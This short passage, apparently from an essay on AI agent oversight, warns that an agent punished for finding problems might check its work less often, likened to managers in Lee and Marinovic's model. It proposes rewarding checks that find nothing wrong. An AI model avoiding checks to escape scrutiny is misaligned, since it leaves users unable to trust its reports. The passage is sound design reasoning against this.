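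All these remedies could backfire if an agent learned that finding a problem only brought trouble. It might then check its work less often, as managers in Lee and Marinovic's model stop looking for news shortly before a compulsory report. Developers could avoid this by rewarding agents for checking, even when they find nothing wrong. Users would then hear regularly about successful checks and have reason to worry if the reports stopped.
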